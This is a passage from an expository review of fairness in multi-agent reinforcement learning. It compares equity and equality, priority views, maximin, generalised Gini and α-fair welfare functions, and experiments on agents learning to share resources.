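Policy 2 gives A a return of 10 and B a return of 3.6. A's return may be higher because A did most of the work, because A moves faster, or because A's reward function gives twice as much reward for each apple. Defenders of equity want to know which of these is true before they object to the gap, whereas strict egalitarians object in every case.

### The argument from unlike cases

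The argument that equity and equality are different aims has three premises:

1. A fair rule treats like cases alike.
2. Equal returns amount to like treatment only if the agents are alike in the respects that matter.
3. Agents often differ in those respects.

The conclusion is that equal returns can be unfair and unequal returns fair.

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, gave the first premise its classic form. A just distribution involves at least two people and two shares, and according to the *Nicomachean Ethics* the ratio between the shares should equal the ratio between the people:

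share of A / share of B = merit of A / merit of B

For Aristotle, if A has twice B's merit, A should get twice as much. He traces quarrels to giving equals unequal shares or giving unequals equal ones. A designer who only has to treat like cases alike can do so by giving everyone the same return. Those equal returns are unfair only if relevant differences also call for different treatment.

Reuel and Ma describe two fairness standards from work on reinforcement learning, for a program that repeatedly chooses between groups whose quality varies. Smooth fairness requires that groups of similar quality have similar chances of selection. Calibrated fairness requires that a group's chance of selection match its chance of being the best, so a group that is best 70% of the time gets 70% of the selections. A program that only maximised quality would choose that group every time.

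A strict egalitarian can accept Aristotle's formula, because it leaves merit undefined and yields equal shares if all agents have the same merit. Aristotle notes that everyone agrees that distribution should be by merit, but they disagree about what merit is. Democrats identify it with the status of a free person, supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence.

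*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), a formal framework for comparing fairness measures, has a similar result about needs. It defines equity as each agent getting at least what it needs, and strict equity as each getting exactly that. In its example of a child care subsidy, strict equity gives each family exactly what it needs to pay for care, so the amounts can differ. But if we stipulate that every agent needs whatever one arbitrarily chosen agent receives, strict equity becomes equality. The dispute is therefore over the second premise, specifically which differences matter.

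Egalitarians have a serious reason to say that few differences between agents justify unequal outcomes. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that nobody deserves their natural abilities, and that even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on fortunate circumstances. The argument looks stronger for software. A designer chose each agent's speed, starting position and reward scale, and training determined how hard it works, so it is hard to see how one program could deserve more apples than another.

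This reply weakens claims based on desert, but equity doesn't always depend on desert. An agent that needs more charge to do its job has a claim to it even if it hasn't earned it. When agents act for people, those people may have contributed different amounts or have different needs. The egalitarian also has to decide what should be equal, which is difficult when the agents differ.

Whether equality and equity differ depends on the task. In Coins, the two players have the same powers and the same rewards, so an unequal result usually reflects how they behaved. In one Cleanup experiment by Mohamed and colleagues, some agents valued apples more than others did. These agents ate about as many apples as the rest but ended with about twice the return, regardless of the training method.

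### Equality of what?

The economist Amartya Sen examined this choice in his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), starting from the fact that people differ. If everyone got the same welfare from the same income, dividing a fixed sum equally would give them equal income, equal welfare and the largest total welfare. When people get different welfare from the same income, these aims conflict.

In Sen's example, a disabled person, A, gets half as much welfare from any given income as another person, B. Suppose they share 10 units of income, and an income of x gives A a welfare of √x and B a welfare of 2√x.

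| Aim | Income of A | Income of B | Welfare of A | Welfare of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal income | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Equal welfare | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Largest total welfare | 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 5.66 |

Maximising the total leaves A worse off in two ways, since A gets less welfare from each unit and also gets fewer units. Sen acknowledges that a disabled person might gain more than others from an extra unit of income, in which case maximising the total would favour that person, but he points out that nothing guarantees this.

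Sen had earlier proposed the weak equity axiom, which excludes such results. *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen* (Gilardone, 2011) states that if one person is worse off than another whenever their incomes are the same, the axiom requires that person to receive at least as much income as the other. The first two divisions in the table satisfy the axiom and the third violates it. The axiom doesn't determine whether A should get more, or how much more.

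Several things could be equal between two learning agents:

- **Resources.** Each agent gets the same number of apples, or the same time on a server.
- **Welfare.** Each agent is equally well off. Equal returns achieve this only if a return of 5 means the same for both.
- **Capability.** Each agent can do the same things with what it has. Sen points out that a disabled person may need things that others don't need just to get around, so equal resources can leave people with unequal abilities.
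- **Opportunity.** Each agent would get the same result for the same effort.
- **Influence.** Each agent has an equal say in the group's decisions. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) compares this aim with equal expected rewards.

Sen objects to judging equity by welfare, which seems the obvious choice because it already reflects needs. A disabled person with a cheerful disposition may have as much welfare as anyone else, and would then get no help with moving around. The same weakness is plainer in reward functions, where a designer can double an agent's return by doubling the numbers in its reward function, without enabling the agent to do anything more.

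Nearly everyone accepts equality in some respect. In *Inequality Reexamined*, Sen argues that this is true even of critics of egalitarianism such as the philosopher Robert Nozick, and of utilitarians, who give the same weight to everyone's gains and losses. So a designer who rejects equal returns usually wants something else to be equal, such as return per hour of work.

That alternative requires more information. Sen used the term *welfarism* for judging outcomes only by the welfare of the people in them. He objected, as Gilardone recounts, that some moral principles, such as equal pay for equal work, don't use information about welfare. Inequity aversion and the measures of spread take only a list of returns as input, so they are welfarist if returns stand for welfare. A reward function for equal pay would also need information about who worked.

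### Effort, circumstances and inputs

The economist John Roemer turned equality of opportunity into a formula in his book *Equality of Opportunity* (1998). He divides the causes of a person's outcome into circumstances, which the person isn't responsible for, and effort, which they are. People with the same circumstances belong to the same type. Opportunities are equal when people who make the same effort get the same outcome, whatever their type.

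But effort also depends on circumstances. Suppose agents that start near the apples typically pick for 80 steps, and agents that start far away typically pick for 40 because they spend the rest of the time walking. An agent that starts far away and picks for 40 steps is trying as hard as most agents in its position. Roemer therefore measures effort by rank within a type, so the middle-ranked agents of both types count as having made the same effort.

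Let v(t, p) be the outcome of an agent of type t whose effort is at rank p, with p running from 0 to 1. Roemer's rule chooses the policy that maximises

∫ min over t of v(t, p) dp

At each rank, the formula takes the outcome of the type that does worst, then averages these outcomes over the ranks. Suppose there are three ranks of effort and two types, near and far. The first policy gives near agents 6, 9 and 12 and far agents 2, 4 and 6. The second gives near agents 5, 7 and 9 and far agents 4, 6 and 8. Outcomes total 39 under both policies, but the first scores (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4 and the second scores 6. Under the second policy, far agents at the highest effort rank still earn twice as much as those at the lowest.

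The psychologist J. Stacy Adams had a different aim in the 1960s. His equity theory describes when people feel fairly treated at work. They compare their own ratio of outcome to input with someone else's, and the relation is equitable when

outcome of A / input of A = outcome of B / input of B

This is Aristotle's ratio with input in place of merit. Inputs include effort, skill, experience and anything else the people involved consider relevant. Adams predicted that when the ratios differ, people feel distress and try to restore the balance, even if the difference favours them. In an experiment by Adams and William Rosenbaum (1962), students who believed they were underqualified for their hourly pay did more interviews per hour than students who believed they were qualified.

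The ratio can be misleading when returns are negative, as they can be when learning agents fine one another. If one agent contributes 5 and ends with −10, while another does damage, counted as an input of −5, and ends with 10, both have a ratio of −2. The outcome is therefore equitable by the formula, even though it punishes the agent that helped and rewards the one that did damage.

Adams and Roemer also treat talent differently. Adams counts skill as an input if the workers think it should count. Roemer considers inborn ability a circumstance and would compensate people who have less of it.

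### Four reasons for the same gap

To compare the rules, suppose that A ends with a return of 10 and B with a return of 5 in all four cases below, which differ only in the reason for the gap.

- **Reward scale.** Ten apples grow, and each agent picks five. A's reward function pays 2 per apple and B's pays 1.
- **Effort.** The agents are equally fast, have separate patches and get 1 per apple. A picks for the whole episode and B for half of it.
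- **Ability.** Both agents pick for the whole episode at 1 per apple, but A moves twice as fast.
- **Need.** After doing the same work, the agents share 15 units of charge, and an agent's return is the charge it receives. A needs 10 units to get through the day and B needs 5.

The table gives each rule's verdict on the outcome (10, 5). "Priority" means maximin, the rule that favours the worst-off agent.

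| Reason for the gap | Equality | Priority | Proportionality to contribution | Range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scale | B has too little | B comes first | B has too little | Fair |
| Effort | B has too little | B comes first | Fair | B has too little |
| Ability | B has too little | B comes first | Fair if output counts; B has too little if time counts | Fair |
| Need | B has too little | B comes first | B has too little | B has too little |

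Equality and priority depend only on the returns, so neither rule can distinguish the four cases, and no other formula that uses only the returns could either. The two rules differ when closing the gap would leave the worst-off agent with less. If the only alternative to (10, 5) were (4, 4), a designer who minimises the gap would choose (4, 4), while one who follows maximin would keep (10, 5), because the worst-off agent gets 5 instead of 4.

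In the reward-scale case, each agent picks half of the apples and gets half of its own maximum, which is 20 for A and 10 for B. Their rewards are therefore equal after range normalisation. This result is right if the scales are arbitrary, as when two programmers chose different units, but harder to defend if the scales measure something real. If each apple A picks feeds two people and each apple B picks feeds one, A feeds twice as many people as B, but the normalised rewards are still equal.

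The effort case is the best one for defenders of equity. B had the same opportunities as A and used half of them. Under Roemer's rule the gap is equitable, because the agents have the same circumstances and different effort. Under range normalisation it is inequitable, because both agents could have earned 10 and only A did. When two agents have the same range, range normalisation is equivalent to comparing their returns.

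A strict egalitarian can still say that B works less only because training happened to leave it that way. But if B gets an equal share whatever it does, it has less to gain from picking, and training may teach both agents to pick less. This incentive argument would justify a gap in returns large enough to keep the agents working, which need not be the two-to-one gap that proportionality requires.

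In the ability case, whether the gap is proportional depends on whether contribution means apples picked or time spent picking. The gap is acceptable under range normalisation because each agent has reached its maximum. Roemer would object, because speed is a circumstance and the agents tried equally hard. If the agents are instead equally fast and more apples happened to grow near A, either could have been the lucky one. Their ranges are then the same, so B also has too little under range normalisation.

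The need case is the most troubling. The outcome (10, 5) meets both agents' needs exactly, which is strict equity in the sense of *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, but all four rules favour moving charge away from the agent that needs more. The rules can account for need only if the designer builds it into the returns. For example, if an agent's return is the share of its needs that are met, up to a maximum of 1, both agents have a return of 1 and all four rules accept the outcome.

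### What people judge to be fair

In *Why people prefer unequal societies* (2017), Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom reviewed research by psychologists and economists on whether people object to inequality itself or only to some of its causes. They concluded that people are bothered by unfairness, not by inequality itself. They argue that people often prefer equal shares in the laboratory because the experimenters give them no reason to treat anyone differently.

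In a study by Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson (2012), children aged 6 to 8 had to divide five erasers between two boys who had cleaned their room. Most children preferred to throw the fifth eraser away rather than give one boy more. When they heard that one boy had done more work, they gave him the extra eraser. Throwing the eraser away looks like levelling down, but children didn't do it when they had a reason to give one boy more.

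Starmans and colleagues also rely on a survey of 5,522 Americans by Michael Norton and Dan Ariely (2011). In the respondents' ideal society, the richest fifth owned about 32% of the wealth, roughly three times as much as the poorest fifth. So the respondents didn't want equality, but they wanted much less inequality than they thought existed, since they estimated that the richest fifth owned about 59%. The survey is therefore better evidence that people accept some inequality than that they prefer unequal societies, as Starmans and colleagues' title claims.

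The exact percentages are also unreliable. Kimmo Eriksson and Brent Simpson (2012) found that asking for percentages made people's answers closer to equal fifths. When they asked for the average wealth of each group instead, people described far more unequal ideals. This result strengthens the case that most people reject strict equality, but it also shows that the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

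Experiments with real money avoid some of these problems. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole, Sørensen and Tungodden, 2007) describes one in which Norwegian business students chose how much to invest and received high or low rates of return at random. Pairs of students then proposed how to divide their combined earnings. The paper estimates that about 44% of the students favoured equal division whatever the investments, 38% favoured division in proportion to the investments, and 18% thought that each should keep what they had earned. The largest group favoured equal division even though the students knew exactly who had invested more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people abandon equality as soon as they have a reason to.

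In later experiments, people with no stake in the outcome decided how to divide money between others. For *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020), Ingvild Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited about 1,000 adults in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. Each participant decided whether to redistribute money between two real workers, one of whom had $6 and the other nothing. In one version a lottery had determined who got the money, and in another the more productive worker had received it. In a third, a lottery had again determined who got the money, but redistributing it reduced the total.

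Participants in both the United States and Norway accepted more inequality when it came from productivity than when it came from luck, and the cost of redistribution made much less difference. The most common view in both, held by roughly two in five people, was that inequality from luck is unfair and inequality from productivity is fair. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians. Almås, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden later ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Again, the source of the inequality mattered much more on average than the cost of removing it, though views varied widely between countries.

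People don't generally make Roemer's correction for circumstances. In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Peter Andre had American participants judge how much workers deserved for their effort. Some workers had worse incentives than others, which discouraged them from working hard. Participants rewarded effort the same way for both groups, even though the disadvantaged workers might have worked harder with better incentives. Some participants thought this was right in principle, while others were unsure what the workers would otherwise have done.

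These findings can help a designer judge what people are likely to accept when agents divide work or goods among them, but they don't show which rule is correct. They also concern cases in which someone explained where the inequality came from. In most of the multi-agent experiments on equal outcomes, the reward function lacks that information.

### Competing uses of "equity"

Papers on agent rewards use "equity" for several of these aims, and often for equality. Zimmer and colleagues use it for the Pigou–Dalton principle. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on resource allocation, generalises this principle. It defines one allocation as more equitable than another if Σφ(xᵢ) is no larger for every convex function φ, such as the square. The squares add up to 116 for (10, 4) and 148 for (12, 2). The definition can only rank allocations with the same total. The paper justifies it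 by assuming that the planner treats everyone symmetrically.

Nguyen and colleagues use the word for nearly equal outcomes among agents with equal entitlements. *Fair Contracts* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) applies it to agents that differ in hidden ways. A central agent learns to offer the others a common contract that equalises their outcomes despite those differences. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues) covers agents with sensitive attributes such as race or gender, and one of its penalties is based on demographic parity, which compares groups.

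Research on assigning objects to agents gives equity another meaning. In *Rawlsian equity* (2026), the lower an agent ranks an object, the stronger its claim to that object. An agent that ranks an object fourth has a stronger claim to it than an agent that ranks it second, because an agent that has to settle for its fourth choice is doing worse.

The term "inequity aversion" adds to the confusion. *Egalitarianism and Evolution* (Torsell, 2026) defines it as a distaste for material inequality, which the reward term also penalises. Demir and colleagues call their aim "fairness" rather than "equity", by which they mean an agent's result relative to its own potential range. They compare it with progressive taxation, under which people who can pay more contribute more.

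| Source | What should hold | Information needed besides the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmer and colleagues | Transfers to worse-off users improve the outcome | None |
| *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* | A fixed total is spread more evenly | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Equally entitled agents do about equally well | Who is equally entitled |
| Tłuczek and colleagues | Outcomes are equal despite hidden differences | None |
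| La Malfa and colleagues | Groups are treated alike | Each agent's group |
| *The AR Fairness Metamodel* | Each agent gets at least what it needs | Each agent's needs |
| *Rawlsian equity* | The agent with the stronger claim has priority | Each agent's ranking of the objects |
| Demir and colleagues (as "fairness") | Agents are equally far up their own ranges | Each agent's range |

Readers make mistakes when they apply a result for one definition of equity to another. Suppose two agents earn returns in proportion to their hours, and one works twice as long as the other. A method based on the Pigou–Dalton principle raises "equity" by moving their returns closer together, so the agent who works longer now gets less per hour than the other. A reader who takes equity to mean reward for contribution would draw the opposite conclusion from the same figure.

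The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues don't show that their method is fair to agents with different needs. Their abstract describes the agents as otherwise heterogeneous, but the formula compares every agent with the same average and ignores differences in entitlement. If one agent needs twice as much as the others and gets it, the method can count the extra amount as a violation. Nguyen and colleagues leave equity for diverse agents to future work.

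The conflict between Tłuczek and colleagues and Demir and colleagues is sharper, because both address agents that differ. In the reward-scale case, equalising outcomes would mean moving return from A to B. By Demir and colleagues' standard, the agents are already equal, and pressure to close the gap in returns can lead the agent with the lower rewards to defect. The ideal outcome under each approach would be unfair by the other's standard, so comparing their fairness scores can't show which method works better.

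Reading range-based fairness as equality causes the reverse problem. An agent that can earn at most 1 scores 1 when it earns that much, while an agent that earns 50 out of a possible 100 scores 0.5. By that measure, the first agent is better off.

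## Welfare functions that favour the worse-off

Agent B gets 3.6 under policy 2, and a designer may want to help B because 3.6 is low, regardless of what A has. Parfit called this alternative to equality the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compared the worse-off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

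The priority view differs from a concern with gaps when A gains and B doesn't. Suppose A's return rises from 10 to 20 while B's stays at 3.6. The gap grows from 6.4 to 16.4, which a designer who cares about gaps counts against the change. On the priority view the change is an improvement, though a smaller one than if B had gained the 10. A loss for everyone is never an improvement on this view, so it avoids the levelling-down objection.

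A utilitarian often favours the worse-off too, because an extra apple may do more good for an agent with two apples than for one with twelve. Moving an apple to the poorer agent would then raise total welfare. The priority view also gives extra weight to welfare itself when the worse-off receive it. The two ideas can lead to the same formula. If a designer adds up the logarithms of apple counts, the logarithm may express how quickly extra apples become less valuable to an agent, how much priority the poorer agent deserves, or both.

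### Maximin, leximin and the generalised Gini function

Maximin is the extreme case of priority, in which only the worst-off agent counts. It scores a joint policy by its smallest return, so the four policies score 2, 3.6, 3.9 and 5, and maximin selects policy 4. Minimising the gap between returns also selects policy 4, but only because B's return rises as the gap narrows. If a fifth policy gave (30, 5.1), maximin would select it over policy 4's (5, 5), while minimising the gap would still select policy 4.

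Maximin also ranks (5, 5) and (9, 5) equally, which violates the efficiency axiom. Leximin compares the worst-off agents first and, if their returns are equal, the second worst-off, and so on, so it prefers (9, 5). Under both rules, a gain of 0.01 for the worst-off agent outweighs any loss to agents who remain better off.

The generalised Gini function allows more moderate priorities. The designer sorts the returns from smallest to largest, u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎, and computes

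w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎

where the weights fall from w₁ to wₙ. Zimmer and colleagues point out that several familiar rules are special or limiting cases.

| Weights | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| All equal | Sum of returns |
| 1 for the worst-off agent, 0 for the rest | Maximin |
| 1 for the worst-off agent, a small ε for each of the rest | Regularised maximin |
| Each weight vastly larger than the next | Leximin |

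The first three rules don't satisfy all the axioms of a fair welfare function, because their weights don't strictly decrease from each agent to the next. Regularised maximin, for example, gives (2, 10, 4) and (2, 7, 7) the same score, because its score doesn't depend on how a given total is divided among the agents above the minimum.

In their experiments, Zimmer and colleagues give the worst-off agent a weight of 1/2 and halve the weight at each rank after that. With two agents, the weights are 1/2 and 1/4, and the four policies score 4, 4.3, 4.2 and 3.75, so policy 2 is best. When the two weights add up to 1, policy 1 is best if the worse-off agent's weight is below 0.56, policy 2 from 0.56 to 0.77, policy 3 from 0.77 to 0.78, and policy 4 above 0.78.

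For two agents, the generalised Gini function is equivalent to the pluralist egalitarian's score, which is the total minus k times the gap. It does not purely express the priority view, because an agent's weight depends on its rank among the others and not on how much it has.

An example with three agents shows the difference. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, from the lowest return to the highest, and the designer can give A and B either (5, 8) or (4, 11), while agent C keeps the same return either way. If C has 20, the second option is better, scoring 7.25 against 7. If C has 6, the first is better, scoring 5 against 4.88. Which option is better therefore depends on C's return, even though the choice doesn't affect C. On the priority view, C's return would make no difference.

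### What Rawls's difference principle covers

Researchers often call maximin Rawlsian, after the difference principle in *A Theory of Justice*. That principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls did not want to call the principle maximin, because that was already the name of a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

The difference principle applies to a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, property law and economic system. It compares the lifetime prospects of representative members of social groups, measured by their share of what Rawls calls primary goods rather than by their welfare. Primary goods are things people need whatever their aims, including income, wealth and positions of authority. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over the difference principle, so a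 government may not, for example, take away the right to vote to raise the incomes of the poorest.

A designer who applies maximin to agents' returns leaves all of this out. A return may be the number of apples an agent eats in 100 steps, and the formula does not protect liberties or opportunities. If trapping A in a corner let B eat slightly more, maximin would favour trapping A as long as A stayed better off than B. A closer application of Rawls would judge the rules of the game, such as who may harvest where and which agents may fine others, by how the least advantaged kind of agent fares under them.

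The restriction to institutions matters because maximin can look unreasonable in small cases. In a 1975 review of Rawls, the economist John Harsanyi imagined a surplus that could pay either to teach mathematics to a gifted person or to train someone with a severe mental disability, who would gain very little. He argued that the difference principle requires the training. Rawls had written a year earlier, in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, that he didn't intend his principle for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. That is a fair defence of Rawls, but a designer who rewards four agents for sharing berries can't use it, because that is a small-scale decision too.

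### The α-fair family

The α-fair family of welfare functions expresses the priority view with a single parameter. Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand developed it in 2000 for dividing the capacity of computer networks. For a parameter α of at least 0, the designer adds up a score U(u) for each agent's return u:

U(u) = u^(1−α) / (1 − α) if α ≠ 1

U(u) = log u if α = 1

For every α, this score grows at the rate u^(−α) as u rises. A small gain for an agent with a return of 2 therefore counts (12/2)^α times as much as the same gain for an agent with a return of 12. This ratio is 1 when α = 0, 6 when α = 1 and 36 when α = 2. The weight on an agent's gain depends only on that agent's own return, as the priority view requires.

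As α grows, the smallest return increasingly dominates the sum, and the rule approaches leximin. At α = 10, a point for the poorer agent already counts about 60 million times as much as one for the richer agent. The four policies illustrate the whole range, and the highest score in each row is in bold.

| α | Score for each agent | Policy 1 (12, 2) | Policy 2 (10, 3.6) | Policy 3 (9, 3.9) | Policy 4 (5, 5) |
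|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | u | **14** | 13.6 | 12.9 | 10 |
| 1 | log u | 3.18 | **3.58** | 3.56 | 3.22 |
| 2 | −1/u | −0.583 | −0.378 | **−0.368** | −0.400 |
| ∞ | Smallest return only | 2 | 3.6 | 3.9 | **5** |

For example, policy 3 scores −(1/9 + 1/3.9) = −0.368 when α = 2. The scores are negative because 1 − α is negative, but only their order matters. As α increases, the choice changes from policy 1 to policy 2 at about 0.16, to policy 3 at about 1.3 and to policy 4 at about 3.2.

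These values reflect how much A loses for each point B gains. That loss is 1.25 points between policies 1 and 2, 3.3 between policies 2 and 3, and 3.6 between policies 3 and 4. A designer who chooses α is deciding how large a loss is acceptable. Zimmer and colleagues leave that choice open because they think it depends on the problem.

When α is below 1, a large enough gain for one agent can make up for another ending with nothing. With α = 0.5, for example, each agent's score is 2√u, so (100, 0) totals 20 and (9, 9) only 12. When α is 1 or more, an agent's score falls without limit as its return approaches 0, so no gain to the others can make up for a return of 0.

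### Proportional fairness and the Nash product

The logarithm at α = 1 follows from the general formula. Subtracting the constant 1/(1 − α) from each agent's score gives (u^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) and doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. As α approaches 1, this expression approaches log u. For example, when u = 12 and α = 0.99, the expression equals 2.52, while log 12 is 2.48.

Adding logarithms gives the logarithm of a product, so the policy with the largest sum of logarithms also has the largest product of returns. The products for the four policies are 24, 36, 35.1 and 25, so policy 2 again ranks first. This product is called the Nash product after the mathematician John Nash, who used it in 1950 to predict how two bargainers would divide their gains.

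Network engineers reached the same rule by another route and called it proportional fairness. As Xu and colleagues define it, an outcome u* is proportionally fair if, for any other available outcome u, the agents' percentage changes add up to zero or less:

Σ (uᵢ − uᵢ*) / uᵢ* ≤ 0

Policy 2 passes this test. In a move to policy 3, A would lose 10% and B would gain 8.3%. In a move to policy 1, A would gain 20% and B would lose 44%. In a move to policy 4, A would lose 50% and B would gain 39%.

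Any outcome u* that passes the test also has the largest Nash product. Moving from u* to another outcome u changes the sum of logarithms by Σ log(uᵢ/uᵢ*). Since log x is never more than x − 1, this change is at most Σ(uᵢ/uᵢ* − 1), which is at most 0 because u* passes the test. "Proportional" refers to the percentage changes uᵢ/uᵢ* − 1, not to contribution.

The Nash product ranks outcomes the same way whatever units each agent's return is measured in. If a programmer multiplies all of A's rewards by 100, every product becomes 100 times larger and the ranking doesn't change. The reward-scale case, in which ten apples grow and A's reward function gives 2 per apple while B's gives 1, shows how unusual this is.

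| α | Apples for A | Apples for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| ∞ | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Maximizing the sum of returns gives every apple to the agent whose reward function has larger numbers, while maximin gives more apples to the agent whose numbers are smaller. The allocation is independent of the scale of each agent's rewards only at α = 1.

By contrast, changing the zero point can make the same rule select any of the four policies. Nash measured each bargainer's gain from what that person would get without an agreement. In the running example, both agents get 0 if they follow no joint policy, so it is natural to measure from 0.

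| Zero point | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | **2,184** | 2,180 | 2,151 | 2,025 |
| 0 | 24 | **36** | 35.1 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 5.25 | 17.85 | **18** | 12.25 |
| 3.5 | Excluded | 0.65 | 2.2 | **2.25** |

With the zero point at −40, the returns in policy 1 become 52 and 42, which are so similar in relative terms that the rule behaves almost like the sum. With the zero point at 3.5, B's return in policy 1 is negative, so it has no real logarithm. Using the product directly doesn't help, because (−5, −5) and (5, 5) both have a product of 25.

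α-fairness requires positive returns, which excludes many ordinary reward functions. Zimmer and colleagues could not apply it directly to their traffic lights, because the reward was the negative of the waiting time. The generalised Gini function still works with negative returns, since adding a constant to every return raises all its scores by the same amount. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* assumes positive rewards and adds a small constant to each expected return, 0.1 in the experiments. This constant also limits the priority that an agent with zero expected return can receive, which at α = 1 is a weight of 1/0.1 = 10.

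### Learning to maximise a welfare function

Researchers had already trained single agents to maximise fair welfare functions. Zimmer and colleagues extended the approach to several agents that learn separately and see only part of their surroundings. Each agent gets information about how its actions affect others, but it can't easily tell whether its own behaviour caused a good or bad result. So an agent that is still learning to earn any reward may lose a useful behaviour because another agent failed.

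Their solution gives each agent a self-oriented policy, which learns to increase the agent's own return, and a team-oriented policy, which learns to increase the welfare function and takes the self-oriented policy's suggestion as one of its inputs. Agents mostly follow the self-oriented policy at the start of training, then use it less and less. From halfway through training, they use only the team-oriented policy.

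Zimmer and colleagues tested this design on the task where ten agents chase targets and grow larger and faster with each catch. Agents with both policies did better on every measure than agents that learned the same welfare function with a single policy. With the generalised Gini function, they also collected more in total and divided it more evenly than agents trained with Jiang and Lu's two-level method, FEN. With α = 0.9, the poorest agent could do better than under FEN, but the coefficient of variation was not lower.

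A second test used traffic lights on a 3 × 3 grid of intersections, some much busier than others. Controllers that each reduced waiting only at their own intersection caused more waiting overall than lights on a fixed cycle. Controllers trained on the generalised Gini function had the lowest waiting times. FEN spread the waiting more evenly than random switching did but caused the most waiting overall, which can happen when a method targets an even spread.

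A designer can also apply a welfare function after training. In *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025), agents learn only how valuable each action is to themselves. A central program then decides who gets what, using those values and the agents' returns so far. Suppose A's returns so far are 12 and B's are 2, and one more item is worth 3 to A or 2 to B. The total grows more if A gets the item, but the sum of logarithms grows more if B gets it, by log(4/2) = 0.69 compared with log(15/12) = 0.22 for A.

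Considering one agent at a time misses how leaving an item for others affects fairness, so Kumar and Yeoh add a correction that discourages well-off agents from taking what others could use. They apply the method to ridesharing, homelessness prevention and job allocation. The designer can change α without retraining, but the method requires a central program that can allocate resources, which the agents in Cleanup and Harvest don't have.

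### Agents that learn to share berries

A welfare function can also be used in training to give a bonus for individual actions. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) built agents called RAWL·E that receive a bonus when they help the worst-off. Four agents look for berries on a grid. They can eat a berry, carry it or throw it to another agent, and they die if their health reaches 0. An agent's well-being is how long it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries.

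After each action, a RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after. It receives 0.4 if that minimum rose, −0.4 if the agent could have raised it but chose something else, and 0 otherwise. This reward is a rough version of maximin, because a tiny improvement earns as much as a large one.

The agents also record which actions they take in which situations. When 90% of them take the same action in the same situation, that behaviour counts as a norm. One norm that emerged was to throw a berry when the agent has high health, it has a medium number of berries, and its neighbours are doing badly.

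Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 test episodes of up to 50 steps. The table gives averages for a version in which each agent can harvest only its own plot and some plots grow more berries than others. The comparison agents used the same learning algorithm without the maximin bonus.

| Measure | Comparison agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
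| Total well-being | 51.5 | 59.8 |
| Fewest berries eaten by an agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.9 | 20.6 |
| Length of episode in steps | 47.4 | 48.2 |

The improvement in the lowest well-being was large. The differences in the fewest and total berries eaten were not statistically significant, and the difference in episode length was negligible. In a second version, where tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground, the effects were in the same direction but weaker. Woodgate and colleagues state that an agent starts with 5 health and loses 0.01 per step, which is puzzling because such an agent could not die within 50 steps even if it never ate.

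The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of maximin. The comparison agents earned 1 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. Woodgate and colleagues lowered the RAWL·E agents' other rewards to offset the bonus, so those agents earned 0.8 for eating and 0.5 for throwing. This made eating less attractive relative to throwing even before the bonus. With the bonus, throwing a berry earns 0.9 if it raises the minimum, and eating it earns 0.4 if that leaves the minimum unchanged. Any reward that favoured throwing this strongly might have produced similar sharing. The study also includes no agents trained on the sum of well-being or on the Nash product.

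### How much altruism cooperation needs

Under a shared welfare function, each agent gives the others as much weight as itself. Xu and colleagues study how much less weight would be enough. Each of their agents maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus c times the logarithms of the others' payoffs. They write α for c, but this α is unrelated to the one in α-fairness. At c = 0 the agent is selfish, and at c = 1 every agent maximises the same sum of logarithms.

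Take a social dilemma with two players and positive payoffs T, R, P and S. If both cooperate, each player's score is log R + c log R. A player who defects against a cooperator scores log T + c log S. Cooperating is at least as good if

(1 + c) log R ≥ log T + c log S

Moving the terms with c to one side gives c(log R − log S) ≥ log T − log R, and so

c ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S)

The numerator measures the temptation to defect, and the denominator measures how much the defection hurts the other player. If T ≤ R, there is no temptation and no altruism is needed. The threshold is at most 1 when TS ≤ R². Xu and colleagues say that this holds for standard payoffs, but it holds in every social dilemma, because the definition requires 2R > T + S and the geometric mean of T and S can't exceed their average.

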